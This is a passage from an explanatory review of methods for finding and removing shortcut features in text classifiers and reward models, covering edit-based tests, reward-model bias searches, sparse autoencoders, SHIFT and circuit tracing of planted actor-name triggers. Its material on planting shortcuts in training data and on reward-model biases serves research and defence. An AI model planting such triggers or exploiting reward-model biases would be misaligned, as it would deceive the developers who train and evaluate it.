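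This argument is mistaken because the edits are meant to test whether BERT uses a word, not whether it should, and BERT should use genuine features. It classifies 92% of IMDB reviews correctly, which it could hardly do without responding to words of praise and blame. Insults such as "idiot" are just as genuine on CivilComments, where removing them caused the largest drop. The edit test rejected genuine features on IMDB but confirmed them most strongly on CivilComments, so it cannot be a filter for them.

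The rule that an edit must preserve the label is a better explanation. To take "superb" out of a positive review and keep the review positive, the editor has to leave other praise in place or add some. One of the IMDB expressions matches only "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful", so a review in which "great" replaces "superb" would pass the check for removal. The prompt forbids such synonyms, but neither automatic check enforces the ban. Even if the editor only deletes the word, the rest of the review remains, and IMDB reviews average 231 words or punctuation marks. The zero therefore shows that BERT can do without these particular words when the text expresses the same opinion in another way, but it is very weak evidence that BERT does not use them.

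Other results in the same experiments suggest that it does. All eight IMDB features had passed the screening step, which means that BERT predicted "positive" unusually often for negative reviews that contained a word such as "superb". When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the corresponding directions from BERT's activations, accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. Erasing a direction removes more than information about a few words, but BERT evidently relied on the information in those directions.

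Experimenters could plant a shortcut in reviews to test whether edits can detect a classifier's reliance on it. They could make a neutral word such as "dragon" predict positive reviews, confirm that BERT uses it, and then check whether removing it makes the prediction less positive. Without such a test, a shift near zero is hard to interpret for any shortcut that has many equivalent forms. For example, if a toxicity classifier reacted to every mention of religion, replacing "Muslim" with "Islamic" would also produce a shift near zero.

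### Errors in the edits

A reviewer checked 100 edits that *UNMASK* had accepted and found that 94 preserved the correct label (49 of 50 for CivilComments and 45 of 50 for MNLI). In the MNLI errors, an entailment or contradiction had drifted towards neutral, for example because the editor had changed "never" to "rarely".

An error rate of 10% matters when the effect is only 7.9 points. Suppose one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and the model correctly lowered the probability of contradiction by 80 points each time. The average drop would be 8 points even if the model used no shortcut. The errors probably contributed less than that, because the five errors were borderline cases. But the individual shifts varied widely, as they would if a minority of edits produced much of the average.

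Edits can also remove too little. In an example from Ravuru and Srivastava, the premise is about temples in Nepal, and the hypothesis denies that they may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". The edited hypothesis says the temples "cannot" take this form because the style is "unknown". The edit passed both checks because the pair is still a contradiction and none of the 21 listed words remains. But the sentence is still negated by "cannot", which is not on the list. If BERT responds to negation in general, tests that use edits like this underestimate how much BERT relies on it.

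The automatic judge adds its own errors. Qwen3-32B agreed with the majority of human annotators on 80.3% of 1,350 MNLI examples, although these came from a collection chosen for human disagreement and are harder than usual. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 15 judge models on edits meant to change the label, and had 90 people label a sample of them. The judges that agreed best with people were unrelated to the model that wrote the edits and had not been trained on the dataset. Ravuru and Srivastava's judge meets both conditions. But even the best of the 15 judges gave estimates of the share of labels changed that differed from the human figure by an average of 22.78 percentage points.

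People found that every sampled edit to SNLI sentence pairs had changed the label, but the judge models recognised the change in only about 38% to 86% of cases. This is worrying for *UNMASK* because a judge with the same weakness would accept edits that had accidentally changed the label. The tested model's correct response to the new label would then look like reliance on a shortcut.

Language models also make changes that nobody requested. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos when it rewrites a text, whatever the requested edit. They correct for this by rewriting the text twice and comparing the two rewrites. Suppose a scoring model adds 2 points for positive sentiment and 1 point for correct spelling, and a negative text with typos scores 0. A positive rewrite without typos scores 3, which makes sentiment look worth 3 points.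 If the language model then makes the rewrite negative again, the typos stay corrected and the score is 1. The difference between the two rewrites is 3 − 1 = 2, the true effect of sentiment.

Double rewriting works if the side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their influence on the score adds to that of the feature. A classifier's probabilities do not meet the second condition near 0% and 100%, where they have little room to change, so its output scores before conversion to probabilities would be more suitable. Double rewriting also does not help if the edit changes the correct label.

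The length of the text and the type of feature affect how clean an edit can be. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), a human check found that 90.2% of model-written edits to research papers had the intended effect, but only 79.4% were minimal. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) could make exact edits when the shortcut was a single opinion sentence in a maths problem. For gender in biographies, it needed one language model to change pronouns, names, honorifics and e-mail addresses, and another to judge the result.

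### What the pipeline cannot find or decide

Ravuru and Srivastava's method can find a shortcut only if it can be written as an expression that a computer can evaluate, which excludes most forms of topic and style. They acknowledge this limit. When the method finds nothing, the data may contain no shortcuts, or only shortcuts that such expressions cannot capture.

The pipeline has only crude safeguards against flagging genuine features as spurious. Its formal definition counts any feature that changes the probability of a label as spurious, which would include "superb" in a film review. The pipeline prompts the language model for patterns that are not essential to the task, and a later filter discards any feature that occurs in more than 90% of the examples with its label, on the assumption that it is part of the label's definition. But genuine features can be much rarer than that. The expression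 for "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful" is true of only 18% of positive reviews. The other stages test whether a feature correlates with the label and whether the classifier uses it, and a genuine feature can pass both tests, as the insults in CivilComments did.

### Reward models as classifiers of preferred answers

Developers of chatbots use a kind of text classifier called a reward model, which gives a score r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. It usually learns from pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. The probability that it assigns to answer A being better than answer B is

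P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ is the logistic function. A difference of 1 point corresponds to 73%, and a difference of 2 points to 88%. Training lowers the average of −log P for the answers that people preferred. A reward model can therefore pick up shortcuts in the same way as any other classifier, for instance by favouring longer answers. The consequences can spread, because developers then train chatbots to produce answers with high scores.

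Ravuru and Srivastava applied their discovery steps to RewardBench 2, a collection of such comparisons. In its safety section, refusing a request for personal information had an odds ratio of 161 for being the preferred answer. Refusing may well be the right response, so this is probably a genuine feature. They did not test whether any reward model used it.

### An evolutionary search for reward-model biases

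Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, instead use a separate judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to decide whether an attribute of an answer is a legitimate reason for a higher reward. They have a language model add the attribute, A, to existing answers and change as little else as possible. R(A) is the average change in reward, and J(A) is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the version with A, with ties counting as half. They call A a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5, meaning that the reward model prefers answers with A and the judge prefers answers without it.

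The search runs separately for each of 20 topics, such as conspiracy theories or debugging code.

1. Six language models of different sizes answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model compares answers to the same prompt and proposes attributes that are more common in those with high rewards. Its instructions do not mention reward-model bias, so that it does not just list biases it has read about.
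3. The researchers estimate R and J for each candidate and discard the weakest. From the rest, they give priority to candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures.
4. A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the third step starts again, for five rounds in total.

The final candidates must also pass a test on text rewritten by three models from different companies, which makes the result less likely to depend on how one model edits text. The researchers then use their own judgement to remove duplicates and any features they do not consider undesirable.

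They applied it to Skywork-V2-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. The search produced 17 candidates in seven of the 20 topics. On new prompts, ten of the 17 had significant effects in the expected direction for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows three of these ten and one candidate that failed.

| Attribute added to the answer | Topic | Change in reward, by rewriting model | Judge prefers it | Confirmed |
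|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.27, +1.20, +1.00 | 2% | Yes |
| Quotation from a named official, without a source | Made-up events | +1.29, +1.24, +1.10 | 8% to 18% | Yes |
| Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.80, +3.20, +2.46 | 17% to 26% | Yes |
| Long bullet points | Ideas for TikTok videos | +6.37, +0.27, +0.99 | 18% to 33% | No |

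The last row shows why several editors are necessary. With only the first rewriting model, which was also the one used during the search, long bullet points would have looked like the strongest bias in the study. When any two editors changed the same attribute in the same answer, the resulting changes in reward had a correlation of only about 0.5.

Repeated variation uncovered the reward model's preference for triple spaces. A method that only compared existing answers could not have found it, because none of the sampled answers contained triple spaces. One answer contained a typo, which led to the candidate "minor spelling or typographical errors". The reward model gave lower scores to answers with such errors, but later variations led to repeated words, then extra spaces, and finally triple spaces.

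This bias also changes direction between topics. Triple spaces raised the reward by 2.37 points on average for conspiracy theories and lowered it by 3.68 points for workplace emails. The average effect was positive in 13 topics and negative in seven. A fixed correction based on answers about politics would therefore make the problem worse for emails.

An automatic search can find a real bias but describe it too narrowly, as happened with the unsourced quotations. Wang and colleagues wrote a more general description by hand, "specific hallucinated details" about an event that never happened, and tested it in the same way. These details raised the reward by 2.52 points, about twice as much as the quotations did, but the judge preferred them in only 16% of comparisons.

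Advice to see a mental health professional is a less convincing example of a bias. The judge usually preferred answers without it, but some people would think the advice reasonable when someone is distressed. A judge model tests more directly than *UNMASK* whether each candidate is legitimate, but the result depends on the judge's values.

To estimate how many biases the search misses, Wang and colleagues injected three known ones by adding a bonus to the reward whenever an answer began with a word like "Sure", contained section headings or contained a list. They then checked whether the language model proposed the right attribute. For openings like "Sure", it often did, even when random noise in the rewards was much larger than the bonus. For all three biases, success depended heavily on the proportion of answers with the attribute and was highest when many answers had it and many did not.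 Each success rate comes from only ten trials, and the experiment covered only the initial proposals, so it does not measure how many biases the full search would find.

Five rounds of variation also seemed to work better than proposing all 320 candidates at once. The researchers ran each version only once, so this result is tentative.

### Training a model to explain rewards

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a reusable model instead of starting a new search each time. Given two answers, the model proposes behaviours that might explain why one received a higher reward. An editor adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the first edit raises the reward and the second lowers it. The researchers use the test results as training data to make the model more likely to propose explanations that pass.

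On new pairs of answers, 38% to 48% of the trained model's explanations passed in both directions, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o. A change of any size in the right direction counts, so edits with random effects would pass in both directions about a quarter of the time. Many of the explanations that passed may therefore have done so by luck.

To identify biases, He and colleagues keep explanations that pass the test and come from pairs where the reward model disagreed with a human preference. Whether a feature counts as legitimate then depends on people's judgements, but the pairs need human labels. For one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, the method found six biases, including padding, overly confident wording and precise-looking statements of uncertainty.

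They then retrained the reward model on pairs in which they had added one of these behaviours to the worse answer. Accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of susceptibility to such tricks, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so knowing the specific biases accounted for only 2.5 of the 8.5 points.

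## Finding shortcuts in a model's internal activations

Editing texts can only test a feature that a person or a language model has already described. Researchers can also examine the classifier's activations to find out what information they contain and which parts of them drive the prediction. This is useful for steering because it shows where in the activations a shortcut is. But people can rarely tell what any one number in an activation represents.

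### How a sparse autoencoder takes an activation apart

Networks seem to represent many more features than an activation has numbers, so each number takes part in representing several features. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing by finding one direction for each feature. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a collection of tests for autoencoders, write the standard version as

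h = ReLU(W<sub>E</sub> x + b<sub>E</sub>)

x̂ = W<sub>D</sub> h + b<sub>D</sub>

The first formula encodes the activation x. Each row of the matrix W<sub>E</sub> checks x for one direction, b<sub>E</sub> shifts the results, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. This gives h, a list with one coefficient for each direction. The second formula decodes h. The columns of W<sub>D</sub> are the directions themselves, and the reconstruction x̂ adds them up in proportion to their coefficients, plus a constant b<sub>D</sub>. Training needs no labels and minimises

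‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ<sub>j</sub> |h<sub>j</sub>|,

where the first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises large or numerous coefficients.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, x = (3, 4), and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can reconstruct x perfectly with 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, or with 5 of the third alone. The coefficients add up to 7 with the first two directions and 5 with the third, so the penalty is lower for the single direction.

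People interpret a direction by reading the texts on which its coefficient is highest. An autoencoder never reconstructs the activations completely. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with 32,768 directions on the 512-number activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The autoencoders failed to reconstruct 1% to 15% of the variance in those activations.

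### Estimating the effect of a direction

Most of these directions have nothing to do with any particular classification task. To find those that matter, Marks and colleagues ask what would happen to some measure m of the model's output if one coefficient were zero:

effect of direction j = m(x with h<sub>j</sub> = 0) − m(x)

For a classifier, m can be the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. If p is normally 0.9 but falls to 0.6 without the direction, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, an effect of about 0.4.

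Running the model again for every direction would take too long. A cheaper estimate multiplies the coefficient by the gradient:

effect of direction j ≈ −h<sub>j</sub> · ∂m/∂h<sub>j</sub>

One forward and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for all directions at once. Marks and colleagues found it accurate except near the input, where it was too low. They therefore used a ten-step version of integrated gradients.

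The calculation is simpler if the classifier is a linear layer that reads the same activations as the autoencoder. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, use the score

(d<sub>j</sub> · P) × (mean of h<sub>j</sub> on texts with the concept − mean of h<sub>j</sub> on other texts),

where d<sub>j</sub> is the direction and P contains the classifier's weights. If d<sub>j</sub> · P is 0.4 and the coefficient averages 2.0 on biographies of women and 0.5 on biographies of men, the score is 0.6. A direction that is equally active on both scores zero, however large its weight.

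The choice of score affects which shortcuts a search can find. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) removed directions from the language model Gemma-2-9B to reduce demographic bias. Removing directions chosen by their estimated effect reduced stereotypes about race, gender and profession, and the model could still recognise which names belong to which group. For bias about education, choosing directions by correlation worked better.

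### SHIFT and the biographies of nurses and professors

Marks and colleagues built a method called SHIFT on these estimates. They tested it on a classifier trained only on biographies of male professors and female nurses from *Bias in Bios*, so gender predicted the label perfectly. A classifier that relies on gender makes no mistakes on this training data, which leaves no errors for methods that learn from a classifier's mistakes. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

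1. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations, using the confounded data.
2. They estimated the effect of every direction in every layer and kept the strongest. The resulting circuit, their term for the parts of a network that produce a behaviour, contained 67 directions.
3. They looked at each direction, reading the passages of ordinary text that activated it most and the words whose probability it changed most. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, for example because a direction promoted words associated with women.
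4. They set the coefficients of those 55 directions to zero, which researchers call ablation.
5. Optionally, they trained the classifier further on the same confounded data.

In the next table, "gender" is the percentage of predictions that match the person's gender, counting "nurse" as "woman" and "professor" as "man". A classifier that ignores gender would score about 50%.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
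|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before ablation | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 directions ablated, chosen by people | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 directions ablated, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 single neurons ablated, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

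The first row shows how strongly the classifier relied on gender. For a male nurse or a female professor, every prediction matches either the person's gender or their profession, but not both. The two accuracies therefore imply that the original classifier predicted the profession associated with the person's gender in about three quarters of these cases. Further training on the confounded data did not restore the shortcut, because the activations no longer carried much information about gender.

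The larger model, Gemma-2-2B, depended more on the last step, further training. The researchers ablated 43 of the 46 directions in its circuit, which raised worst-group accuracy from 18.2% to 50.0%. Further training then raised it to 92.9%. Ablating 43 random directions instead gave a worst-group accuracy of 18.0%.

Lin and colleagues' theorem that pooled data cannot show which features are stable does not apply to SHIFT, because the people in the third step know what the task is. But they also knew that gender was the shortcut, because they had built the training set. The experiment therefore shows that people can recognise gender among 67 directions when they expect to find it, but it is weaker evidence that they would notice a shortcut nobody had suspected.

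### Deleting "she" works about as well

The confounded biographies may also be too easy a test. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a critique posted on the Alignment Forum, repeats the experiment but ablates only some of the directions at a time. Ten of the 55 directions belong to the embedding layer, which represents each word before the network combines it with others. Ablating only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% in the worst group, close to the result for all 55, while ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

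Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the training texts also worked. A classifier trained on the remaining text reached 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% in the worst group, which matches SHIFT with further training. However, that classifier read an earlier layer than the one in SHIFT, and at the same layer deletion gave only 86.5%. Deletion may have worked so well because the task had only two occupations. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that it was not enough with all 28.

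A commenter on *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* accepted the main criticism and worried that if SHIFT succeeded only because it amounted to deleting words, it might fail wherever deleting words fails. The commenter also pointed out that SHIFT can expose a correlation nobody has noticed, while deletion requires knowing which words to delete. The experiment did not test this advantage, which is the one that matters for detection.

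### A score for removing spurious correlations

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders, which in *SAEBench* they call spurious correlation removal. The score is

S = (A<sub>abl</sub> − A<sub>base</sub>) / (A<sub>oracle</sub> − A<sub>base</sub>).

A<sub>base</sub> is the accuracy of the classifier trained on confounded data, A<sub>abl</sub> is its accuracy after ablation, and A<sub>oracle</sub> is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. With a base of 60%, 78% after ablation and an oracle at 90%, the score is

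(78 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 18/30 = 0.6.

The ablation has closed 60% of the gap, so it scores 0.6. By the same formula, SHIFT on Pythia-70M scores 0.86 without further training. The same score can correspond to different final accuracies. For example, going from 60% to 66% with an oracle at 70% also scores 0.6.

This score measures how well a known shortcut can be removed more than how well an unknown one can be found. To choose which directions to ablate, Karvonen and colleagues train a second linear classifier on labels for the spurious signal, such as gender, and take the directions that affect this classifier most. Their main results use 20 directions. A high score means the autoencoder represents gender separately from profession, so someone who already knows that gender is the spurious signal can remove it.

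In the 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues also tried a version closer to the original, with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of the human judge. The researchers gave it the five texts that activated a direction most and the five words that the direction promoted, and it rated from 0 to 4 how closely the direction was related to each concept on a list. Gender was on the list, so this version does not test discovery either. Even after the researchers adjusted the prompt, the model's agreement with human ratings was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It tended to miss relations that people saw, and a judge of this kind would probably miss more if it had to pick out shortcuts without a list.

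The label "spurious" is also somewhat arbitrary in this test. Classifiers built on Gemma-2-2B relied mainly on profession even when the training data confounded it with gender. For professors and nurses, their accuracy on balanced data was 86% for profession and 64% for gender. Because there was so little gender bias to remove, the researchers ablated profession instead, which raised accuracy for gender to 83% and lowered accuracy for profession to 65%. The test therefore measures how well an autoencoder separates two known concepts, regardless of which one is spurious.

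### What autoencoders miss

One way an autoencoder can miss a shortcut is by failing to reconstruct the part of the activation that contains it. Marks and colleagues found that leaving the unreconstructed part out of a circuit severely disrupted the model's behaviour on a grammatical task, so this part is not just noise. Nobody can interpret its individual directions, so a person reviewing the circuit would see that something in it matters but not what it is.

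The sparsity penalty causes another kind of miss, called feature absorption. If one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal", the autoencoder can use fewer nonzero coefficients by having a "pig" direction for pigs and a "mammal" direction for all other mammals. Karvonen and colleagues describe how a direction for words beginning with S might activate on 95% of them but not on an arbitrary 5%. Similarly, a direction that seems to represent "female" could fail to activate on texts about nurses, and ablating it would leave part of the shortcut in place.

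Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders with about 4,000 to 65,000 directions each. The larger ones reconstructed activations better and their directions were easier to describe, but most types became worse at removing spurious correlations as they grew. The main exception was the Matryoshka type, which learns broad and narrow features together. The researchers suspect that other large autoencoders split a concept into many fragments, so ablating a few directions removes only part of it.

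A direction can be easy to describe without being informative about the model. When Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders on a network with random weights, a language model could describe the resulting directions almost as well as those from the trained network. But these autoencoders were much worse at removing spurious correlations, so researchers still need to test a direction's effect even when its label is readable.

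General autoencoders can also miss rare features, because they learn from general text. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, cite evidence that capturing a concept found once in a billion tokens (words or word pieces) may take an autoencoder with a billion directions. They specialised the existing autoencoders by training them further on about 8 million tokens of text, which they retrieved from a large collection for its similarity to five biographies. Using the specialised autoencoders in SHIFT raised worst-group accuracy on the nurses and professors by 12.5%. The researchers ranked directions by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced data and chose how many to ablate by accuracy on profession, without a person judging any of them. The gain is evidence that general autoencoders represent gender in biographies incompletely, but not that specialised ones make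 an unknown shortcut easier to find.

Autoencoders with different random starting weights learn different directions, so a search with only one can miss a direction that another would have found. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) combines several, either by pooling autoencoders with different starting weights or by training each new one on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct. These combinations removed spurious correlations better than a single autoencoder did.

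Detection may not need autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared them with simple probes, small classifiers trained directly on the activations. Autoencoders at first looked promising for identifying spurious correlations in datasets, but simple methods without them gave similar results. This finding and the experiment on deleting pronouns are reasons to try the simpler methods first.

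### Actor names and the attention heads that read them

Researchers can also locate a shortcut without an autoencoder, by tracing it through the network's existing parts. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) did this for actors' names in film reviews. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to answer "A" for a negative review and "B" for a positive one. Each review consisted of two sentences, chosen around an actor's name if there was one.

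In the main experiments, the researchers planted the names of arbitrarily chosen actors in 72 of the 24,862 training reviews, or 0.3% (the paper gives 0.03% in one place). A "good" actor, such as Tom Hanks, appeared only in positive reviews, and a "bad" one, such as Nicolas Cage, only in negative ones. At test time, the researchers put each name into both positive and negative reviews. The table gives average accuracy for four models, each with its own pair of actors.

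| Test reviews | Good actor | Original name | Bad actor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

To summarise the harm, Eshuijs and colleagues average the accuracy lost when a misleading name replaces the original one:

½ [(84.1 − 54.3) + (69.9 − 33.4)] ≈ 33 points

The effect was large for so few examples, but it varied. In negative reviews, the good actor's name lowered accuracy by 24 to 51 points, depending on the model. When names appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews, two of the four models lost less than one point on negative reviews, so planting a name at that rate did not always create a shortcut. When names appeared in 1%, the models misclassified nearly every review with a misleading name.

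To find where the name takes effect, the researchers used path patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another.

1. Run the model on a review with the planted name, and record the difference between its scores for "A" and "B".
2. Run it on the same review with a random name of the same gender and length, and store the activations.
3. Run it on the first review again, but replace the output of one component with the stored one, and see how far the score difference moves.

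The method also controls which later components receive the replacement, so it can separate a component's direct effect on the answer from its effect through other components.

GPT-2 consists mainly of attention heads, which copy information from one word's position to another, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. When the bad actor appeared in positive reviews, one attention head in a late layer had by far the largest direct effect, and two others had smaller effects. No MLP layer had a significant direct effect. In a second round, the researchers patched only the inputs to these heads and found that these inputs came mainly from MLP layers, above all the first.

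They conclude that early MLP layers add information about the actor at the position of the name. Late heads, which they call label heads, then carry a signal for one label from there to the end of the text, where the model answers. To test this, they gave the model reviews with a random name and replaced only this circuit's activations with those produced by the bad actor's name. Accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 when the reviews contained the bad actor's name itself. The circuit therefore explains a bit more than half of the drop, and the rest must come through other parts of the model.

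### From label heads to suspicious words

Eshuijs and colleagues turned this finding into a detector called head-based token attribution. Its basic quantity is how strongly a vector z favours "A" over "B":

LD(z) = z · (W<sub>u</sub>[A] − W<sub>u</sub>[B]),

where W<sub>u</sub>[A] and W<sub>u</sub>[B] are the weights that the model uses to compute its scores for the two answers. The detector first selects the set H of heads whose output at the last position has an LD above some threshold, in either direction. The score of the word piece at position i is then

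HTA(i) = Σ<sub>(l,h) ∈ H</sub> A<sub>i</sub><sup>l,h</sup> · LD(x<sub>i</sub><sup>l−1</sup> W<sub>VO</sub><sup>l,h</sup>).

Here x<sub>i</sub><sup>l−1</sup> is the activation at position i just before layer l. The matrix W<sub>VO</sub><sup>l,h</sup> converts it into the vector that head h would copy from that position, and A<sub>i</sub><sup>l,h</sup> is the share of attention that head h gives position i from the last position. If a head gives "Cage" 60% of its attention and the copied vector favours "negative" by 4, the name scores 2.4. If "superb" gets 10% of the attention and its copied vector favours "positive" by 2, it scores −0.2.

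The researchers compared this detector with LIME and integrated gradients on 1,000 positive reviews, each with the bad actor's name and again with a random one. A good detector should score the planted name higher. One measure was the chance that a randomly chosen planted name outscores a randomly chosen ordinary one. On this measure, head-based attribution and LIME did about equally well, and both beat integrated gradients. The other was Cohen's d,

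d = (μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>2</sub>) / σ,

which divides the difference between the two average scores by their pooled standard deviation. Head-based attribution did best here. A wide gap matters in practice because an auditor has to choose a cut-off without knowing the right answers. The method is also cheap, since it needs one run of the model for each text, while LIME needs a thousand or more.

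This test compares planted names only with other names, so it does not measure how often the detector would rank a planted name above a word like "terrible". In reviews without planted names, its top-scoring word pieces included "good", the "10" in "4/10", and the end of "Tarantino". "Good" is a genuine feature and "Tarantino" may be a natural shortcut, but the score does not distinguish them. Rare shortcuts were harder to detect. When the planted names appeared less often in training, the most important head treated them much like random names.

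Eshuijs and colleagues also warn that a token's high score may reflect context stored at its position rather than the word itself. A model that correctly uses a whole sentence may store the result at the final token, such as a full stop. The detector would then highlight the full stop, even though the information came from the other words. The "10" in "4/10" is a mild case, since its score depends on the "4" before it. This could be a serious problem for word overlap or negation in MNLI, where the evidence is spread over two sentences.

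### Switching off the label heads

Because the detector identifies attention heads as well as words, the researchers could test its output by switching those heads off. The table shows accuracy before and after switching them off in the model trained with the names Tom Hanks and Nicolas Cage.

| Test reviews | Good actor | Original name | Bad actor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive | 97.7% → 89.4% | 82.5% → 82.2% | 62.9% → 81.4% |
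| Negative | 31.6% → 61.8% | 72.5% → 73.1% | 88.7% → 74.8% |

The average accuracy lost to misleading names fell from 30 points to 6, and accuracy with the original names hardly changed. Nearly all of the remaining loss comes from negative reviews containing the good actor's name, which still lowers accuracy there by 11 points. Eshuijs and colleagues note that other heads may partly compensate for those that are switched off.

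This is stronger evidence than a high attribution score that the model uses the shortcut, because intervening on the suspected mechanism removed most of the effect. But the case was favourable, since the shortcut was a name at a known position and the training data had taught the model exactly two such names. The results are also for only one small model. The label heads promote a label whether the evidence for it is spurious or genuine, so switching them off would do more harm in a classifier where they also carried most of the genuine evidence.

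### A location without a name, or a name without a location

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) searches a trained model's activations, without group labels, for patterns that lead to unreliable predictions. It then retrains the model so that its predictions no longer depend on those patterns. This automates the search for shortcuts that people do by hand in SHIFT. But the patterns have no names, so an auditor cannot tell whether the model has stopped using a shortcut or a genuine feature that happened to be unreliable in the data.

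Concept-level detection has the opposite limitation. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models for Text Classification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used ChatGPT to mark which concepts each text contains, such as food in a restaurant review, and then measured whether a classifier favoured one label for texts with a given concept. Classifiers did so when the concept and label were correlated in the training data, as did language models when the correlation was in the examples in their prompt. A shortcut found this way already has a name and can cover many different words. However, someone has to supply the list of concepts, so the method misses any shortcut not on the list, and it does not locate the concept in the network.

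## Steering a classifier away from a detected feature

The four main ways to steer a trained classifier each require different information from a detector. In the table, h is an activation, v is a unit vector and α is a strength.

| Operation | What it does | What the detector must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a vector | h′ = h + αv | A layer and a direction with the right sign |
| Projecting out a direction | h′ = h − (v · h)v | A layer and a direction (the sign does not matter) |
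| Ablating a component | Sets a neuron, an autoencoder coefficient or an attention head's output to zero or to a typical value | A list of components |
| Shifting output scores | Raises one label's score and lowers the other's | Which texts to correct, and towards which label |

Adding the same vector αv to every text's activation only moves the threshold between the labels if a linear output layer takes that activation as input. With output weights w, every score changes by α(w · v), so a text with the shortcut still outscores the same text without it by as much as before. Steering can change this gap only if it adds the vector in an earlier layer, so that later layers can respond differently to different texts, or adds it only to some texts. Projection doesn't have this problem because it subtracts more from texts in which the feature is stronger.

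Shifting output scores is the only operation that doesn't require knowing where the network represents the feature. The feature's name is enough if a program can recognise the feature. For example, developers can correct a reward model's preference for long answers by subtracting a fixed amount from an answer's score for each character.

### A direction that is partly wrong

Suppose a network represents a shortcut along the vector s and a genuine signal along g, and that these are orthogonal and have length 1. The detector returns v = 0.8s + 0.6g, which is closer to the shortcut but contains some of the genuine signal. Projecting v out changes the two vectors as follows:

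s − 0.8v = 0.36s − 0.48g

g − 0.6v = −0.48s + 0.64g

The squared length of the first result is 0.36² + 0.48² = 0.36, and that of the second is 0.48² + 0.64² = 0.64. By this measure, 36% of the shortcut and 64% of the genuine signal remain. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, give the general rule that removing one direction leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of another's squared length, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between them.

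The squared lengths understate the damage because both results lie on the same line and point in opposite directions. If a text contains an amount a of the shortcut and b of the genuine signal, only the combination 0.6a − 0.8b survives. The classifier can no longer distinguish more of the shortcut from less of the genuine signal. What this does to a linear classifier depends on how much it used each signal:

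| Score before steering | Score after projecting out v |
|---|---|
| a + b | −0.12a + 0.16b |
| 2a + b | 0.24a − 0.32b |
| b | −0.48a + 0.64b |

In the first row, steering removes most of the classifier's dependence on the shortcut, but also 84% of its response to the genuine signal. In the second row, it makes the classifier count genuine evidence toward the wrong label. The last classifier did not use the shortcut before steering, but afterward it treats the shortcut as evidence for the opposite label.

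Such a direction can result even when the shortcut is correctly named. Suppose a and b are each 1 or −1 and agree in 87.5% of the training texts, as they might if both predict the label. The mean activation of texts with a = 1 minus that of texts with a = −1 is then 2s + 1.5g, which equals 2.5v, even if the features are labeled perfectly. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) similarly argues that trained probes tend to pick up correlated features along with the intended one. Taking the difference within counterfactual pairs, which differ only in the shortcut, would give 2s, which is the right direction.

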